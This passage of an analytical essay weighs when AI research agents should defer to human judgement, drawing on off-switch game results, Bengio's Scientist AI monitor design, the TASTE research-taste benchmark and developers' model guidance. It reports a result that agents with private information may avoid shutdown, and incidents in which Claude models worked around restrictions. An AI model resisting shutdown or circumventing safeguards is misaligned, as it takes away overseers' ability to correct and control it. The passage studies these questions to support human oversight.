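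Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the person knows the true value and chooses well, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person always chooses correctly, and is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

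If the person chooses correctly with probability *a*, waiting is worth

6*a* − 4(1 − *a*) = 10*a* − 4.

This is more than 2 only if *a* is above 60%, so the robot should wait only for someone who is right more often than it is. The basic rule gives the same answer if asking carries no penalty. If the robot were 95% sure the action was good, the person would have to be right more than 95% of the time. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

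Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot less certain than its evidence justifies, as a designer might do for safety, strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, so it could be large for a research agent, which may have thousands of possible experiments. They conclude that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective". This is a good argument for making an agent's confidence accurate rather than making it timid in general.

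The game assumes that the person knows whether the action would be good, which fits household tasks better than research. A chemist knows that a cheap catalyst would be good and a fire would be bad, but may not know which one a new reaction will produce. If the chemist switches the agent off, the agent learns what the chemist fears, but that fear may be wrong.

The agent may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational. An agent that has watched a reaction all night, for example, may know that stopping the cooling would be dangerous. Sharing its measurements can never lower the expected result under optimal play, but the paper also shows that the agent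 may defer less when it can share only some of what it knows. A laboratory that wants its agent to accept correction should therefore show the chemist all the evidence and also have an off-switch that the agent can't disable.

### A predictor that leaves action to others

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that doesn't act. It would generate theories to explain the data, estimate how likely each is, and answer questions by averaging over them. Researchers could use its predictions to design experiments, then decide for themselves which to run.

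The system could also check an ordinary agent's proposed actions and block any whose estimated chance of causing harm is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain. If the estimate is 0.5% but the true chance could plausibly be 3%, a system with a 1% threshold should probably block the action.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed that this solvent is safe" from "this solvent is safe", so that the system learns to judge claims and not just to repeat them. The training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. When someone asks a question, the system would compare the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent, and give no answer if

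log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it stays silent > α.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If answering raises the chance of an accident from 0.1% to 0.5%, the natural log of the odds rises by about 1.6, so a system with α = 1 stays silent. It makes sense to compare the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent because silence can also do harm, for example when a chemist needs to know how to cool an overheating flask.

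The difference is also about 1.6 if the chance rises from one in a million to five in a million, although the added risk is a thousand times smaller. Under the basic rule, this second case would justify silence only if the accident were about a thousand times worse. Designers would therefore need a looser α for minor accidents than for catastrophes, or the system would withhold useful answers to avoid tiny risks.

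The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Among predictors that fit the training objective equally well, let *R* be the largest share that would be dangerous, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply this share. The chance of getting a dangerous one is then at most *C* × *R*. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward. This is plausible, but they haven't measured either number. They also specify what the data-labeling software must do, but don't provide the software.

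The theorem explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which may be the most common kind in unfamiliar research. An honest predictor with only the evidence available in 1900 could have been as wrong about radium as Marie Curie was. The 2025 paper also accepts that the system could miss a good theory. It compares the search for theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter, and suggests that the system at least consider all the theories scientists have already proposed.

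Scientist AI could preserve much of the value of research, since it has no reason to avoid making predictions about new things. But people or other agents would have to run the experiments, and they would face the same choice of whether to act, test, ask or stop.

### Who is the better judge of research?

For ordinary laboratory settings, a team can estimate error rates from its records. Measuring who is better at deciding which research to do is much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to do this for AI safety research. A language model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

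The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points. Nearly all the models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

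If the researchers' labels are right, the best model errs on 40% of these pairs and a person on 23%. If asking a question sets the work back by 10 units, asking is worthwhile whenever a bad choice would set it back by more than about 59, so an agent should usually ask before it commits to a research direction. But the 23% error rate applies only to pairs with a clear winner. Before the discussions, and with less confident judgments included, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. On a close call, one expert's quick opinion may therefore add very little, and the laboratory may need two people to discuss it, which takes more time.

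Judgments that agree with experts could also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which succeeded. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that people had too little time, about 10 minutes per proposal by the commenter's estimate, and that the model used too little text to reason and couldn't search the web. A longer test might raise both scores, and we can't tell which would rise more.

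Models may also be too optimistic. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models whether the methods in *SoundnessBench*, a collection of 1,099 real machine learning proposals, were sound. The correct answers came mainly from reviewers' judgments. The models were persistently biased toward optimism. An agent with this bias would underestimate its error rate when judging its own plans, so it would ask too rarely and skip worthwhile tests.

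A person can correct for this only with a clear account of the evidence. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) proposes that every AI research result should come with both the claim the evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't support. For example, the chemistry agent could report that a catalyst worked in three 5-milligram trials, but that nobody has shown it to be safe in a 10-liter tank. Li gives no measurements of how much this helps, but it would let a chemist see what to test next.

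### What developers tell their models

Developers' written guidance on when to ask is fairly close to the basic rule. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome. When it writes software, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions.

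An agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer loses less by asking, so it can ask more often. If the penalty for asking falls from 10 to 2, the agent in the first example should ask even when the penalty for an error is only 100. This works well in a laboratory, where an agent can usually analyze old data while it waits for a chemist to approve a new reaction.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models acknowledges that waiting for people can take a lot of time, and encourages models to keep working in the meantime. It advises special caution just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It says it is better for a model to report that it can't do a task than to get around a safeguard.

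Microsoft's draft code of conduct makes this last point a requirement. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This restricts a research agent much less than avoiding the unfamiliar would. An agent that wants to heat a new mixture above the laboratory's limit would have to stop and report the problem, but it could run any new reaction within the limit. Under this rule, badly chosen limits can block good experiments, as when the A-Lab's software could not regrind a powder that needed it, so someone has to read the agent's reports and change those limits.

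Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and written guidance doesn't guarantee behavior. Claude models worked around restrictions in the incidents that Anthropic reported in October, nine months after it published the constitution. Explicitly offering the option to stop in each task may help. When Anthropic did this in its replays of the sealed-replica incident, the model stopped every time.
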